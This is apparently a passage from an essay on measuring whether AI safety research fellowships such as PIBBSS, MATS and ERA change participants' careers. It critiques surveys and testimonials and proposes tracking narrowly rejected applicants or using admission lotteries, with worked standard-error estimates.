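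PIBBSS's organisers, for example, estimated that the fellowship had significantly affected 12 fellows, in a retrospective that also said they had applied for money to run it again. They were unusually frank about their failures, so there is little reason to suspect dishonesty. But after spending a summer helping 20 researchers, they were badly placed to judge what those researchers would have done without that help.

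Some better evaluations may exist in private. PIBBSS offered to discuss a more detailed report with evaluators who accepted limits on sharing it. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, said that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS in depth several times but never shared the results publicly. Funders may therefore have better evidence than the public does, but a philosopher deciding whether to spend a summer on a fellowship can't check it.

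Missing replies can change a result considerably. Of the 10 PIBBSS mentors who answered the 2022 survey, 8 found the fellowship a good use of their time. Another four mentors didn't answer, so the share among all 14 could be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Only 46% of MATS alumni answered its alumni survey, so those results could be off by far more.

Asking fellows what they would have done otherwise doesn't solve the problem either. In figures Kidd quoted, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining two such different answers makes the effect look more certain than it is. Thomas-Walters also points out that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and suspects that such motivated people would have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but they would still have needed to find a mentor.

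Praise is weaker evidence still. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* presents testimonials from twelve fellows between 2022 and 2025. ERA had 54 fellows in the summers of 2023 and 2025 alone, so it could probably have found twelve satisfied people even if most had gained little. One testimonial is more useful than general praise because the fellow credits ERA's advice with changing how they promoted a research project, Deep Ignorance, and an outsider could check this with the fellow's collaborators. By contrast, nobody outside the programme can check a prediction that Ammann and Nešić list among their highlights, a mentor's estimate of a 20% chance that an unnamed fellow would surpass everyone else in alignment.

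Career statistics are also hard to interpret. Thomas-Walters argues that a job placement makes the field larger only if the fellow would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. The second condition matters more as the number of applicants grows, and Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026.

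Universities may differ from think tanks in this respect. Little changes when a think tank hires one AI governance researcher instead of another who is equally good, but if a philosophy department hires a former CAIS fellow instead of a Kant specialist, the amount of AI safety research probably increases even though the number of philosophers doesn't. An evaluator would have to ask whom the department would otherwise have hired.

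### Following the applicants who nearly got in

A better test would track the applicants a programme narrowly accepts and those it narrowly rejects. The two groups should be similar when they apply, so if the accepted group does much better later, the programme probably helped. Thomas-Walters proposes a more exact version called regression discontinuity, which uses applicants' scores to estimate whether outcomes jump at the admission cut-off.

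The method assumes that small differences in score mean little. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale, early on and again later. The average hardly moved, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, so many ratings rose or fell by more than a point. An assessor that uncertain can tell strong applicants from weak ones but can't reliably separate the twentieth from the twenty-first.

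Programmes could run such a test without changing whom they admit. On the application form, they would ask for permission to use the data for research and make clear that refusing wouldn't affect an applicant's chances. They would publish their definitions of success before seeing any results. For non-technical scholars, success should include holding a university post while continuing to work on AI safety, because a programme that counted only jobs at safety organisations would class Weil as a failure.

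Researchers who don't know which applicants were accepted would then check public records of jobs and publications after one, two and three years. Thomas-Walters suggests measuring outcomes at 18 months, but three years would suit academics better because journals publish slowly. A separate panel could judge quality by reading a sample of each group's work with the names removed. A commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 to answer a survey. Paying 200 people that amount in each of three years would cost $30,000, or about 2% of the grant to CAIS.

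The greatest practical obstacle is the size of the cohorts. Suppose that after three years 50% of the accepted group and 30% of the rejected group work on AI safety. With ten people in each group, the standard error of the difference (a measure of how far chance typically moves it) would be:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10) = about 0.21

With ten people in each group, the standard error is 21 percentage points, slightly more than the effect, so the study would be nearly useless. With 100 in each group, it would fall to about 7 points, and the effect would be easy to detect. A programme with 20 fellows a year might have only ten near the cut-off and would need ten years to reach 100. Several programmes would have to pool their results, but few admit many lawyers or philosophers.

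Rejected applicants are much easier to find. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a 2026 Cape Town programme that had ten fellows and accepted about one applicant in 100, which implies roughly 1,000 applications.

Rejected applicants can also join another programme. Chris Clay, who compiled profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, found that over 10% did another fellowship afterwards. If someone rejected by PIBBSS goes to ERA and stays in the field, the comparison will make PIBBSS look less effective, even if fellowships work well. Good rejection letters would have a similar effect. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* urges organisations to help rejected applicants find other opportunities and improve their skills. Organisations should do this,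 but the study would have to record the help they give.

Kidd's main objection is that mentors at MATS volunteer their time and choose their fellows, so the programme can't make them accept people they don't want. That is a good argument against admitting fellows at random, but not against looking up the people mentors turned down. Mentors' choices may even help, because an applicant whom PIBBSS liked but couldn't match with an available mentor would make a good comparison, having been rejected for reasons that had little to do with ability.

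A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, raised the more serious difficulty that the three best participants in a group of 15 may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a study of borderline applicants would miss them. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Weil's case suggests that this isn't always true, since a law professor working on climate policy might never have turned to AI without PIBBSS. The test would be more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places than to one deciding whether the programme should exist.

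A lottery would provide stronger evidence. Organisers could admit their clear favourites and draw lots for the last few places among applicants they couldn't choose between. This would be easiest at a programme like CAIS's, where fellows work independently and no mentor has to accept a stranger. Other charities have randomised scarce opportunities. Malengo, which helps Ugandan students study in Germany, has early results from a randomised trial, even though a place at a university abroad matters at least as much to an applicant as a summer fellowship. 89% of Malengo's students answered its September 2025 survey.

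No AI safety programme appears to have published a test of either kind. The closest example Thomas-Walters found in effective altruism was a 2024 study in which Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed people who attended the movement's conferences and compared their changes over time with those of a control group. The study didn't use the conferences' admissions decisions, which would have provided a better control group. Outside the movement, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt used near-misses in 2018 to study grants for early-career researchers, so the method already works for academic careers.

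ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to Thomas-Walters, and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. PIBBSS could start sooner, with its 2022 applicants. It interviewed about 40 people for 20 places that year, so about 20 reached the last stage without becoming fellows, and more than four years have passed since then. Comparing 20 fellows with 20 rejected applicants would still give a standard error of about 15 percentage points, too large to detect a modest effect. But if PIBBSS followed up the rejected applicants with their consent and found that most of the 20 now work on AI safety, its claim to have changed the course of 12 careers would be much harder to believe.
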